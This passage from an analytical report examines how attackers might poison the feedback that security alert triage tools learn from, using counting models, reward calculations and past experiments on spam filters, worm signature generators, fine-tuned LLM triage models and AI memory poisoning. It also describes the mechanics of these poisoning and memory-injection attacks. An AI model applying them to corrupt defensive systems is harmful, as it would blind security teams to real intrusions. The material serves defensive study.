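An analyst can also create one of Sentinel's temporary exceptions from a single incident, without any machine learning. Microsoft says the form already contains the users or addresses that might have caused the false positive, and the analyst can widen a condition from one address to an entire subnet, a block of neighbouring addresses.

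### When other customers' closures count

Several vendors let one customer's closures influence the alerts that another customer sees. The clearest case is the Global Confidence Score in Sumo Logic's SIEM. According to Sumo Logic's documentation, the model behind the score compares the pattern of rule matches in a new insight with patterns from insights that customers worldwide closed as "False Positive" or "Resolved". The score runs from 0 to 100 in steps of five, and a high score means the insight probably deserves action. When Sumo Logic announced the feature, it said the model uses anonymised data from all customers as well as each customer's own rules, and retrains continually.

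Other vendors describe something similar in less detail. SentinelOne's copilot, Purple AI, has a "Community Verdict" to help analysts prioritise alerts and a "Similarity Analysis" that draws on what SentinelOne calls its community. Techzine, a trade publication, described an earlier feature, Global Alert Similarity, as a score that compares results from other customers worldwide. IBM's *AI-enhanced triage and detection* advertises that it automatically closes or escalates alerts from Amazon's cloud, using algorithms "honed globally across all our customers."

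Rapid7 trains its model on the work of its own managed SOC and offers the model's suggested verdicts to customers who run their own SOCs. *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* leaves unclear what the percentage in its title measures, since the percentage is also called a "benign alert closure rate" in the text. If it is the share of closed alerts that were harmless, a tool that closed every alert in the Illinois network would have scored 99.99% while missing every attack.

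Pooling closures can make poisoning harder. Four hundred closures at one company are a small part of what thousands of companies record, so an attacker would need to flood many SOCs to change a common pattern's score. But for a rare pattern, the attacker's closures might be most of the evidence, and their effect would reach companies that were never flooded. A SOC that received a low score for this reason would probably have no way to find the closures behind it or correct them. With pooling, an attacker could also become a customer and record false dispositions directly, without deceiving an analyst. None of these vendors reports such a case.

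Other designs rely more on each customer's own closures. Stellar Cyber stores each customer's memory separately. Guided response searches for similar incidents only within the same organisation, although its grading model learns from many organisations in a region. AACT uses both a customer's own closures and global rates, but the customer's closures affected its scores more.

### What one bulk closure adds

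Suppose that an analyst selects four hundred incidents with the same pattern and closes them all as false positives. The number of examples this creates depends on how the tool counts:

| Tool | What the bulk closure adds |
|---|---|
| AACT | Up to 400 resolved alerts in the category's counts, within minutes |
| Guided response, grading model | Up to 400 training examples; each region keeps at most 1,000 per pattern and grade |
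| Guided response, similar incidents | At most five stored cases per pattern and grade |
| Security Alert Triage Agent | No lessons, unless the analyst teaches each one separately |
| Insight Trainer | Up to 400 closures in the data behind its suggestions |
| Sentinel's exclusion suggestions | Up to 400 closures that may point to the same user or machine |

AACT's formula adds one for every alert, whether the analyst closed it alone or with hundreds of others. Turcotte and colleagues found large spikes in the alert data on some days and attribute many of them to misconfigured rules or failures to remove duplicates. Duplicates are normally removed before AACT counts alerts, so an attacker who triggered 400 identical alerts might add far fewer than 400 to the count.

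Freitas and Gharib introduced the cap of 1,000 to save computer memory, but it may also hinder attackers somewhat. If analysts across the region had graded 10,000 incidents of the same pattern as false positives, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 40 of the attacker's 400. If the pattern came from a rule that only one company used, all 400 could end up in the sample. The cap of five on stored cases is much tighter, but the attacker would not need more than five, because an analyst sees only five similar incidents.

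Grouping alerts into incidents could matter more than either cap. Defender links alerts that share an account, machine or address. Four hundred login alerts from one address might become a single incident, and closing it would give the grading model one example. An attacker could avoid the grouping by using many unrelated addresses and accounts, but producing the noise would then take more work, and it might look more like a coordinated attack.

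## How many closures it takes to lower an alert's score

The effect of four hundred closures depends on how the tool counts them, its starting assumptions, how many real attacks it has on record, and how low a score must be before an alert closes without review. A simple counting model, which does not describe any particular product, illustrates how these factors combine.

### A counting model

The model estimates the chance that an alert with a given pattern comes from a real attack as

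p = (1 + true positives) / (5 + closures)

where closures include the true positives. The 1 and the 5 are the starting belief. Before any alert has closed, the tool behaves as if it had already seen five, one of them real, so p starts at 20%.

In this example, the tool closes an alert automatically when p is below 2%. After analysts close ten alerts as harmless, p is 1/15, or 6.7%. After 45 closures, it is exactly 2%. The 46th lowers it to 1/51, or 1.96%, so the tool closes the next alert without review. An analyst who closes four hundred login alerts in one action would easily exceed 46 closures.

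The number depends heavily on the starting belief and on any confirmed attacks:

| Starting belief | Harmless closures needed with no confirmed attacks | With one | With four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, worth five past alerts | 8 | 57 | 204 |
| 20%, worth five past alerts | 46 | 95 | 242 |
| 50%, worth five past alerts | 121 | 170 | 317 |
| 20%, worth fifty past alerts | 451 | 500 | 647 |

Each confirmed attack raises the number of harmless closures an attacker needs by 49, because a score of 2% means one real alert for every 49 harmless ones. The quiet rule fired 40 times last year, and four of those alerts were real attacks. Its alerts start the year with a score of 11%, and an attacker would need 206 more harmless closures to hide them.

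Alerts beyond the 46th make the lowered score harder to correct. If the SOC discovers one attack after 46 harmless closures, p rises to 3.8% and analysts see the pattern again. After 400 harmless closures, one discovered attack raises p only to 0.5%, and the SOC would have to confirm eight attacks to bring it back above 2%.

If the tool counts only the last 30 days, two harmless closures a day are enough to hold p below 2%.

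Many patterns would fall below 2% without an attacker. A login rule that produces 60 harmless alerts a day would do so on its first day. In the Illinois network, where about one alert in 10,000 belonged to a successful attack, a 2% threshold would probably hide most of the queue. An attacker therefore gains most from flooding a rule that seldom fires or whose alerts are often real, since the tool may already rank alerts from other rules low.

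### Weights that several patterns share

The counting model keeps a separate tally for each pattern. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present in an alert, and turns the total into a probability, so what it learns from one alert also affects the scores of others that share some of its features. The examples here are inferred from how such classifiers work, not measured in a flooded SOC.

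In logistic regression, a common linear classifier, the total is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 20% corresponds to −1.39 and 2% to −3.89. In its simplest form, training on one alert changes the weight of each feature present by

change = learning rate × (label − p)

where the label is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless alert. A harmless closure pushes the weights down by 0.20 times the learning rate when p is 20%, but by only 0.02 times the rate when p is 2%, so the later closures in a flood do less. A confirmed attack at 2% pushes the weights up by 0.98 times the rate. That is 49 times as hard, the same ratio as in the counting model.

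Suppose every alert in the flood has the same four features: the login rule, an outside address, a night-time hour and an unfamiliar login program. They always appear together, so training lowers their weights equally. To bring the pattern from 20% to 2%, each must fall by about 0.63. (This ignores the constant that most classifiers add to every score.) Later alerts then score as follows, if a successful login adds 3 to the total and each alert without one started at 20%:

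| Later alert | Before the flood | After |
|---|---|---|
| Has all four features | 20% | 2% |
| Has two of the four | 20% | 7% |
| Has all four, and a login succeeded | 83% | 29% |
| Has two of the four, and a login succeeded | 83% | 59% |

The successful login keeps its weight because it never appeared in the noise. An alert for a real attack that includes a successful login still scores well above the 2% threshold, although it may rank below other alerts in the queue.

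The rest of the training data also limits how much the flood can lower a real attack's score. If past attacks came from outside addresses at night, their labels help keep the weights on those two features high, and training lowers the weights on features found only in the flood more. The unfamiliar login program is therefore the most useful of the four features to the attacker. If no past attack used it, hundreds of harmless alerts can train the model to treat it as a sign of safety, and the attacker can then use it for the real attempt. If the flood and the real attack share only features that most past attacks also have, the flood lowers the real attack's score much less.

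### Near-duplicates among retrieved cases

A tool that looks up similar closed cases needs far fewer of them. Say it retrieves the five most similar to a new alert, and that before the flood these were three attacks, with similarities of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.80, and two harmless cases, with 0.75 and 0.70. The effect of the flood depends on how closely its alerts resemble the new one:

| Similarity of the noise to the new alert | Attacks among the five retrieved cases |
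|---|---|
| No flood | 3 |
| 0.78 | 3 |
| 0.86 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 |

Five near-duplicates are enough to produce the last row, and the other 395 have no effect. When the noise is at 0.86, the attack case at 0.90 stays in the set no matter how many alerts the attacker triggers.

If the tool takes a simple vote, the estimated chance of an attack falls from 60% to 20% or zero. A language model might detect that all five cases were closed within the same minute, if the records include the time. It might also have evidence unaffected by the SOC's past closures. The agent in *REFINE*, for example, can consult threat intelligence, look up the machine involved and check file fingerprints.

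### When a rule fires too often

Some tools lower a score without any verdict at all. In Jérémy Canale's simulation study, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the software gives each signal the weight

w = s / (1 + f/10)

where s is the signal's own score and f is how many times its rule fires in a day. A signal with s = 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 when its rule fires once a day and 0.08 when it fires ninety times. No analyst has to close anything.

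The software adds these weights to a risk score for the account or machine concerned:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − w)

The risk halves every six hours. An alert appears when the risk reaches 0.7 and either two different signals contribute or one signal weighs at least 0.5. At one firing a day, the example signal can raise an alert by itself. At seven firings a day, its weight falls to 0.47, and it can't raise an alert without a second kind of signal, however often it repeats. In theory, an attacker could therefore stop a rule from raising alerts by itself by making it fire seven times a day. Because f counts the rule's firings, noise on one machine would also weaken the same signal on other machines.

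SOCs have a good reason to discount frequent signals. A milder formula in the same study, which divides s by 1 + log(1 + f), produced 290 false positives a day. The stronger formula produced 30 a day and still found 62% of the attacks.

In its closest test of this weakness, Canale varied how much new software a simulated company installed, but did not deliberately flood a rule. One signal fires when a program runs for the first time, which can reveal malware but also happens with every ordinary installation or update. The system found 70% of attacks that used new malicious programs when no software was added, but only 5% with 300 new harmless programs a day. False positives stayed at about 38 a day, so analysts watching only the size of their queue would have had no warning.

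The weighting also did badly on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where signals about users logging in to unfamiliar machines fired 32,000 times a day. At that rate, a signal with s = 0.8 has a weight of 0.00025. The rarity-weighted system found none of 169 simulated intrusions, although it also had only one kind of log.

If the software keeps updating f, the discount should shrink as f falls after the noise stops. An attacker who relies on this discount rather than on recorded closures would therefore have to keep the noise going until the real attack.

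### A reward that favours closing

The 2% threshold in the counting model was arbitrary. A designer can set a threshold directly, but can also create one without intending to, through the rewards used in training. Canale trained a small language model to triage alerts by reinforcement learning. Apart from some points for citing the right evidence, the reward was:

| Model's answer | Alert is harmless | Alert is an attack |
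|---|---|---|
| Close it as benign | +1 | −1 |
| Send it for review | 0 | +0.5 |
| Call it malicious | −0.5 | +1 |

If the chance of an attack is p, closing earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and sending the alert for review earns 0.5p. Closing pays better when

1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4

Calling the alert malicious has an expected reward of 1.5p − 0.5, where p is the probability that the alert is an attack. Calling it malicious is the best choice only when p is above 50%, so a model that perfectly maximised the expected reward would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack.

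The reward implies that a missed attack is only slightly worse than an unnecessary review. Compared with review, closing an attack loses 1.5 points, and reviewing a harmless alert instead of closing it loses 1. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* derives the threshold from the two costs:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

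That study assumed that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 9.1%. Combining the formula with the counting model, and again starting from 20%, gives the number of harmless closures an attacker would need:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Harmless closures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 7 |
| 49 | 2% | 46 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9,997 |

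The last row uses the earlier example of a $10 investigation and a $100,000 loss. A SOC that set its threshold by those costs would be much harder to poison, but it would close very few alerts automatically, because few alert patterns have been closed as harmless ten thousand times.

It is unclear whether Canale's model learned to close alerts that had less than a 40% chance of being real. In all six runs that left some attack types out of the training data, reinforcement learning raised the share of alerts about those types that the model closed from 36% to between 43% and 86%. Canale suggests that the reward encouraged this and that the model gave unfamiliar attacks the lowest chance of being real. Canale could not check this because the trained models reported 0.9 confidence in every answer. In one run that included all the attack types, the same reward reduced the share of attack alerts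 wrongly closed from 27% to 16%. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large would lower the threshold to about 15%, but two runs with that penalty gave mixed results.

The simulator supplied true labels, so none of these errors came from poisoned feedback. If a SOC computed the reward from its analysts' dispositions instead, each alert in a flood that an analyst closed as a "false positive" would earn the model a point for closing alerts with that pattern.

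### Alerts that nobody sees again

Once p falls below the threshold, the tool stops receiving the evidence that could raise it. In the counting model, no alert with this pattern reaches an analyst after the 46th harmless closure. If the tool counts its own closures as harmless, p keeps falling, to about 0.1% after another thousand closures. If it leaves them out, as Sophos does when it trains AACT, p stays at 1.96%. In either case, even a real attack would not raise the score, because no analyst would see the alert and record a true positive.

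This loop is complete only if the software removes alerts. Ndichu and colleagues distinguish filtering, which removes alerts before they reach the queue, from prioritisation, which changes their order. With prioritisation, an analyst may still review an alert at the bottom of the queue on a quiet day.

Learning theorists call a version of this problem "apple tasting". The learner receives the correct label only when it predicts 1, which for a triage model means showing the alert to an analyst. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. Users can report spam that reaches the inbox, but they seldom see legitimate messages that the filter has hidden, so the filter usually gets no feedback on those mistakes.

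Mathematicians can calculate how the missing feedback affects the number of mistakes. If one of the rules the learner is considering is always right, and the learner sees every label, the best learner for many problems makes a limited number of mistakes however many cases arrive. With apple-tasting feedback, the number of mistakes can grow roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as many alerts could mean about ten times as many mistakes. Even to do this well, the learner must sometimes show an alert that it would otherwise dismiss. The result also treats all mistakes as equally serious, but a SOC might suffer far more from one dismissed attack than from a hundred unnecessary reviews.

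Statisticians call the wider problem selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from fields including health care, hiring, finance and content moderation. The list is explicitly incomplete and does not include security operations, so applying the idea to alerts is an inference. The match is close, but a SOC can be worse off than a court, because a court has no outcome for the defendants it jailed, whereas a triage tool may record a "false positive" for an alert that nobody examined.

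The gap also distorts measurements. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) compares selective labels with verification bias in medicine, where doctors give the definitive test to only some patients and so misjudge how accurate a diagnosis is. If analysts in a SOC examine alerts from ten attacks and recognise nine, while the software closes alerts from five more, the measured missed-attack rate is 10%, but the true rate is six in fifteen, or 40%.

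Testing the model on newer data might not reveal this. Ndichu and colleagues recommend training a filter on older alerts, testing it on later ones and reporting how its performance changes. But if the filter has already hidden a pattern, the later data contains no analyst's verdict on it. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same general problem, that the data for judging a new system comes from the decisions people want it to improve.

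One common statistical correction gives more weight to the few labelled examples from a neglected group, which fails if the group has none. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often cannot solve the problem of missing labels, even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. It proposes filling in some of those labels using cases on which experts consistently agree. This could backfire in a flooded SOC, because if analysts have all learned to dismiss login alerts, their shared dismissals would be used as labels.

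Disagreement between analysts may be more useful. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on the fact that somebody else might have labelled a case that one person left unlabelled. If one analyst closes login alerts unread and another investigates them, and the SOC assigns alerts more or less at random, the second analyst's findings are evidence about the alerts the first one ignored. This works only for alerts that still reach an analyst, and it fails if the second analyst takes a colleague's advice to "just close it".

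A small initial difference can be enough to start such a loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. The area is chosen by drawing a ball from an urn, with one colour for each area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the 11% rate. In a simulation with data from Oakland, California, the busier of two areas should have received 57% of the visits but ended up with all of them.

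A triage model could reach that point faster than the urn model. In the urn model, a visit that finds nothing has no effect, whereas closing an alert as harmless lowers its score. The urn also keeps sending the officer to both areas for a while, but a fixed threshold can immediately cut off review of a pattern. An attacker can also choose which pattern falls behind, and the police model includes no such opponent.

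Discarding old data did not prevent the loop in the Oakland simulation, where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. It would prevent the loop in the counting model with a 30-day window, because p returns to 20% when the old closures expire, and analysts then see the pattern again. So discarding old data helps only if the tool's estimate returns to a value high enough to show the alert, whereas AACT's investigation rate returns to zero.

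Reports from other sources weaken the loop. Ensign and colleagues added crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where the officer is. If these reports reflect the true crime rates and count as much as the officer's own discoveries, their formula sends the officer to the area with a 10% crime rate on 46% of days. The correct share is 48%, and the formula gave zero without the reports. With crime rates of 1% and 10%, the quieter area gets about 5% of visits instead of the correct 9%.

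For a SOC, the equivalent is a customer's complaint, or an alert from a different rule that leads an investigator back to the closed alert. Sophos already learns of most mislabelled alerts from its customers. But a customer may not notice an intruder who steals data quietly, and a report that arrives after the theft can correct the score only for the next attack.

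## What attacks on other learning filters show

The calculations so far show how closures could lower an alert's score, but they use simplified tools and invented alerts. Evidence that an outsider can retrain a real defence comes mostly from filters that sort email, network traffic or requests to language models. Spammers have tried this against Gmail, and researchers have done it in experiments since at least 2006. These cases differ from the suspected SOC attack in who wrote the label, how much of the data the attacker controlled, and whether an overworked person made a decision in between.

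### Spam filters

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter that learns from emails labelled as spam or legitimate. SpamBayes gives each word a score. Leaving out an adjustment for words it has rarely seen, the score is

score = (share of spam containing the word) / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

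The attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary vocabulary. The victim correctly labels it as spam, and the filter starts to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and one word appears in 20 of the legitimate emails and one of the spam emails. Its spam score is 0.05. After 101 attack emails containing the word, the score rises to 0.83. The same attack on a common word that appears in 500 legitimate emails and 50 spam emails raises its score only from 0.09 to 0.23. Rare words are easier to poison because the filter has fewer existing examples to outweigh the attack, and the same is true of detection rules that seldom fire.

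Nelson and colleagues made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail by adding 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training set. Each attack email contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, so the 1% figure understates the attacker's control over the training data. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other training mail together. Security alerts have a limited set of fields, so an attacker usually can't fit that much text into one, and the 1% figure should not be applied to a SOC.

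In a second, more relevant experiment, the attacker wants to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid, and sends spam containing words the bid is likely to use. The researchers added 300 such emails to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words correctly, the filter's verdict changed on 60% of the 20 target emails. Someone planning an alert flood also has to guess which features matter, and this result suggests that a partial match can be enough.

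Both experiments made the filter block good mail, whereas feedback poisoning is meant to let an attack through. Nelson and colleagues thought that attack emails labelled as legitimate could get spam into the inbox, but they did not test this. They also assumed that the victim would label every attack email correctly, so the experiments did not cover labelling mistakes caused by fatigue.

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried the more dangerous direction, reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how many reports the spammers filed or whether any attempt changed the filter. He recommends limiting how much of the training data a small group of users can supply.

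The Gmail campaigns are good evidence of motive, since the spammers evidently knew the filter learned from feedback and thought it worth attacking. They are weaker evidence about SOCs because the spammers submitted the false labels themselves and did not have to trick anyone else into submitting them. The closest equivalent in security would be a customer who records false dispositions in a product that pools alert closures across customers.

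Kaspersky, a security company, tested what an attacker could do without access to the labels. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes the experiments on DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious email while Kaspersky updates its other filters. DeepQuarantine examines only technical headers, the lines that mail programs add to a message. Its training labels come from the company's main anti-spam engine, which also checks the message's text.

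The imagined attacker wants Kaspersky's customers to stop receiving a rival company's email. They send messages with headers like the rival's and text that is obviously spam. The engine labels these messages correctly, but DeepQuarantine doesn't receive the text that justified the label, so it learns to associate the rival's headers with spam. A triage model that never receives the login result could make a similar mistake.

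Kaspersky's researchers added the imitation headers directly to the training data, already labelled as spam, instead of sending the spam themselves, and varied the amount. Once these made up about 5% of the data, the model's output leaned strongly towards quarantining the rival's real email. For a model trained on 100 million messages, an attacker would have to send about five million, which the company expected its monitoring to detect.

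The attack needed much less poisoned data when the researchers added a marker. Some mail programs put a timestamp in a header, so the researchers set the timestamp in the poisoned headers to the date the new model would go live. About 0.1% of the data, or 100,000 messages in 100 million, was then enough to affect the rival's mail on that date. In an alert flood, the unfamiliar login program could serve as the same kind of marker.

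Precision and recall, the usual measures of a filter's quality, hardly changed in any of these experiments. When the researchers set the timestamp a year ahead, no test revealed the attack before release. A SOC that checked a retrained model only against its usual test alerts could therefore miss a change that affected one rare pattern.

### Worm signatures and network traffic

In the 2000s, researchers built tools that collected suspicious network traffic and automatically wrote a signature for each new worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. One of these tools, Polygraph, looked for byte strings that suspicious samples had in common. Its designers reported that it still worked when 80% of the samples were noise.

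That figure is based on ordinary noise. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) simulated a worm that sends a decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy resembles that copy but lacks the bytes needed to break into a machine. Polygraph tends to group each copy with its decoy and build a signature from what they share. That signature doesn't match the next copy, because the worm changes most of its bytes each time.

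Polygraph writes three kinds of signature, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if none of the three was useful. They ran two groups of tests, with different text in the decoys:

| Decoys per copy of the worm | Share of samples that were decoys | Successful attacks, first group (45 runs) | Second group (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 44% | 20% |
| Two | 67% | 62% | 85% |

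The researchers had to write their own version of Polygraph because the original was not public, and each test used only five copies of the worm. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the difference between random and deliberate noise. Noise designed to mislead the tool did so at levels where random noise had not. A vendor that tests a triage model only against random labelling mistakes could overestimate its resistance to an attacker.

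Like alert noise that is useful to an attacker, a decoy does no damage and resembles the real attack. But Perdisci and colleagues only needed an automatic classifier to collect their decoys as suspicious, whereas a SOC attacker would have to get an analyst to dismiss the noise.

Nelson and colleagues describe a related attack by Chung and Mok on another signature tool, Autograph. A machine first behaves suspiciously so that Autograph starts collecting its traffic, then sends traffic that looks legitimate. Autograph writes blocking rules from this traffic, and the rules cut off legitimate users.

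Some detectors have no labels to poison. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on one such detector, using data from Abilene, a research network with 12 main sites. The detector learns what normal traffic looks like from measurements taken every five minutes. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the main ways the measurements vary together, and counts traffic that doesn't fit these patterns as an anomaly.

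The simulated attacker controls one site and wants to hide a later denial-of-service attack along one route. For a week beforehand, they add traffic to that route in varying amounts, with more when the site is already busy. The detector comes to treat large swings on the route as normal. The share of attacks it missed rose as follows:

| Average extra traffic on the attacked links | Missed attacks |
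|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 4% | 8% |
| 10% | 24% |

In a slower version, which the researchers call Boiling Frog, the attacker increases the noise over several weeks. Increasing traffic by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of escaping detection. This resembles the steady stream of alerts that becomes part of a SOC's average, although the attacker in this study had to control a site in the network.

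The attacker in this experiment succeeded through activity alone, without touching the detector or its records and without relying on anyone's mistake. The result applies most directly to tools that discount frequent signals without waiting for an analyst. It applies less directly to tools that learn from closures, because an analyst who examines the new activity might recognise it as an attack.

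### A triage model that dismissed one user's alerts

Only one of these experiments used security alerts and a triage model. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, to label alerts as benign or malicious. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a particular task.

The researchers wrote 1,000 synthetic alerts about suspicious programs, 850 benign and 150 malicious. Each alert contained only a user's name, a short text and a label. To poison the set, they added 100 malicious alerts about a user called Alice, all falsely labelled benign, so the poisoned alerts made up 9% of the total. They kept another 100 of Alice's malicious alerts for testing:

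| | Accuracy on the ordinary test set | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama, clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen, no fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

The poisoned Qwen model dismissed 100% of Alice's malicious alerts, but the cleanly trained one already dismissed 71%. Poisoning therefore added 29 percentage points in Qwen, compared with 80 in Llama.

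It is also unclear whether the poisoned models treated Alice's alerts differently from other users'. A model that labeled every alert benign would dismiss all of hers too, and would score about 85% on alerts with the original mix of benign and malicious. Both poisoned models scored 82.7%, and the untuned Qwen model scored 17.3%. These figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the untuned model had labeled every test alert malicious and the poisoned ones had labeled every test alert benign. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how often the poisoned models dismissed other users' malicious alerts, a figure that would resolve the question.

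In the paper's scenario, the attacker publishes a poisoned model that does well on a benchmark, and a security team downloads it. The attacker has full control of the labels and doesn't need analysts to supply them. The labels were also plainly false, since the text of one example alert names Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool. In an alert flood, analysts would instead record the labels in good faith.

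Karlsen and Eilertsen also cite research by Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as the model and its training data grow. If that held for triage models, a vendor could not rely on pooling many customers' closures to dilute an attacker's. But the finding concerns documents planted in a language model's training data, and it may not apply to a classifier that counts closures.

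### Poisoned memories

A tool that stores memories can change its behaviour without any retraining, so an attacker may need far fewer entries. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested whether a single attack could plant a false memory in an AI assistant. ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts.

A stored memory may have no effect. The study also measured how often the model stored the memory, retrieved it later and followed it. Attacks on the model's answers succeeded by this measure in 41% to 74% of cases when the later question was related to the memory, but in at most 1% when it was not. Results varied more for attacks meant to make an agent act, which succeeded in 3% to 66% of related cases. A false memory about login alerts would probably have little effect on other kinds of alert.

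Genuine memories can make a false one less effective. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested an agent that already had six genuine memories. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, attacks succeeded 6% of the time when the agent retrieved three memories for each question and 38% when it retrieved ten. The highest success rate with a small Llama model was about 27%. One false entry would have less influence in a SOC with thousands of closed cases, unless it closely matched the later alert.

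An agent may retrieve a poisoned memory without acting on it. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), an agent using the model GLM-5.3-Flash and a memory system called Letta retrieved the poisoned memory every time, but achieved the attacker's goal in only 15% of cases. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the agent retrieved the memory in only 72% of cases, but achieved the goal in 46%. *MemoryGraft* (2025) reports that 23 of the 48 records an agent retrieved were poisoned, but this figure doesn't measure how often those records would have changed what the agent did.

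*Membrane* (2026) studies a system closer to a security copilot, a guard that learns from feedback which requests to a language-model agent are safe. Its results give some reason to doubt the threat. The simulated attacker controlled 10% or 20% of the feedback after a clean start, labelling harmful requests as safe in one version and safe requests as harmful in the other. At 20%, successful attacks rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, while wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%.

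The guard resisted poisoning because it retrieved poisoned entries only 2.3% to 7.5% of the time, and a separate check removed 33% to 40% of those. Flooding one detection rule might work better, because all the resulting labels would concern the pattern that the attacker plans to use. A copilot might also lack the second check.

The attacker in *Membrane* supplied false feedback, but *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a defence can also learn a harmful policy from a genuine event. The attacker stages a real attack, and the defence writes and stores a policy to prevent a repeat. The policy blocks that attack but also keeps interrupting legitimate work. Nobody writes a false label or tampers with the memory. The suspected SOC attack has the same structure, except that it would make the tool too permissive.

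Repetition may be a weakness of attacks on an agent's memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack for working only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, since simply removing duplicates would stop it. An attack that relies on four hundred identical login alerts could fail for the same reason.

Outside the laboratory, Microsoft researchers examined links in email over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to write promotional claims into AI assistants' memories. Most of the links were in "Summarize with AI" buttons, and a user who clicked one unknowingly asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and the prompts' success varied between assistants and over time. The attack needs a user to click, but that user isn't judging whether the claim is true,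 whereas an analyst does judge an alert.

### How the cases compare

The main cases differ in what the attacker supplied and in who wrote the label:

| Case | Attacker supplied | Who wrote the label | Share controlled | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | Emails | The victim, correctly | 1% of emails, but most of the words | Block good mail |
| Bursztein | Emails and labels | The spammers, falsely | Not reported | Let spam through |
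| Securelist | Email headers | Researchers, in place of an automatic engine | 5%, or 0.1% with a timestamp | Block good mail |
| Perdisci and colleagues | Network traffic | An automatic classifier, by assumption | Decoys were 50% to 67% of samples | Stop the tool from recognising a worm |
| Rubinstein and colleagues | Network traffic | Nobody | 4% to 10% extra traffic | Hide an attack |
| Karlsen and Eilertsen | Alerts and labels | Researchers, falsely | 9% of alerts | Hide one user's attacks |
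| *Hidden in Memory* | A false memory | The assistant stored it | One attack | Change later answers |
| *Membrane* | Feedback | The attacker, falsely | 10% or 20% of feedback | Allow harmful requests or block safe ones |

None of these attacks involved a tired human between the attacker and the learning step. Nelson and colleagues' attack comes closest, because in practice a user would label the spam, but that user only has to recognise it as spam.

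These experiments did not include an analyst, who could make the attack easier or harder in a SOC. An exhausted analyst might close a batch that an automatic classifier would have flagged, but a careful one might recognise the flood and stop it. None of the experiments measured how often either would happen, so their success rates are not estimates for a SOC.

These attacks make the learning step hard to dismiss. The attacker's task in the work on network traffic is the closest to an alert flood, because they only have to generate activity and the defence does the rest. Kaspersky's experiment adds a labeller who judges correctly, but on evidence that the model never sees. The best evidence of wrong human verdicts in a working SOC is still the two cases at Sophos, which no attacker is known to have caused.

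### Whether anybody has documented the whole chain

No published incident or experiment appears to cover the whole chain, from an alert flood, to analysts closing alerts, to a retrained security tool missing an attack. A news report or a vendor's incident notes might contain an account that researchers have not picked up.

*Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning* (2020), a paper written in French, may also be an exception among the experiments. It describes a detector that links unusual events into a graph. Before showing the graph to an analyst, the detector compares it with earlier alerts that analysts ruled false positives. If the graph closely resembles one of them, the detector drops it and raises no alert. An attacker who got one harmless version ruled a false positive might therefore hide a similar attack without needing four hundred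 closures. The paper's title includes an automated evaluation of robustness to poisoning, so the paper is the most likely place to find an experiment close to this one.

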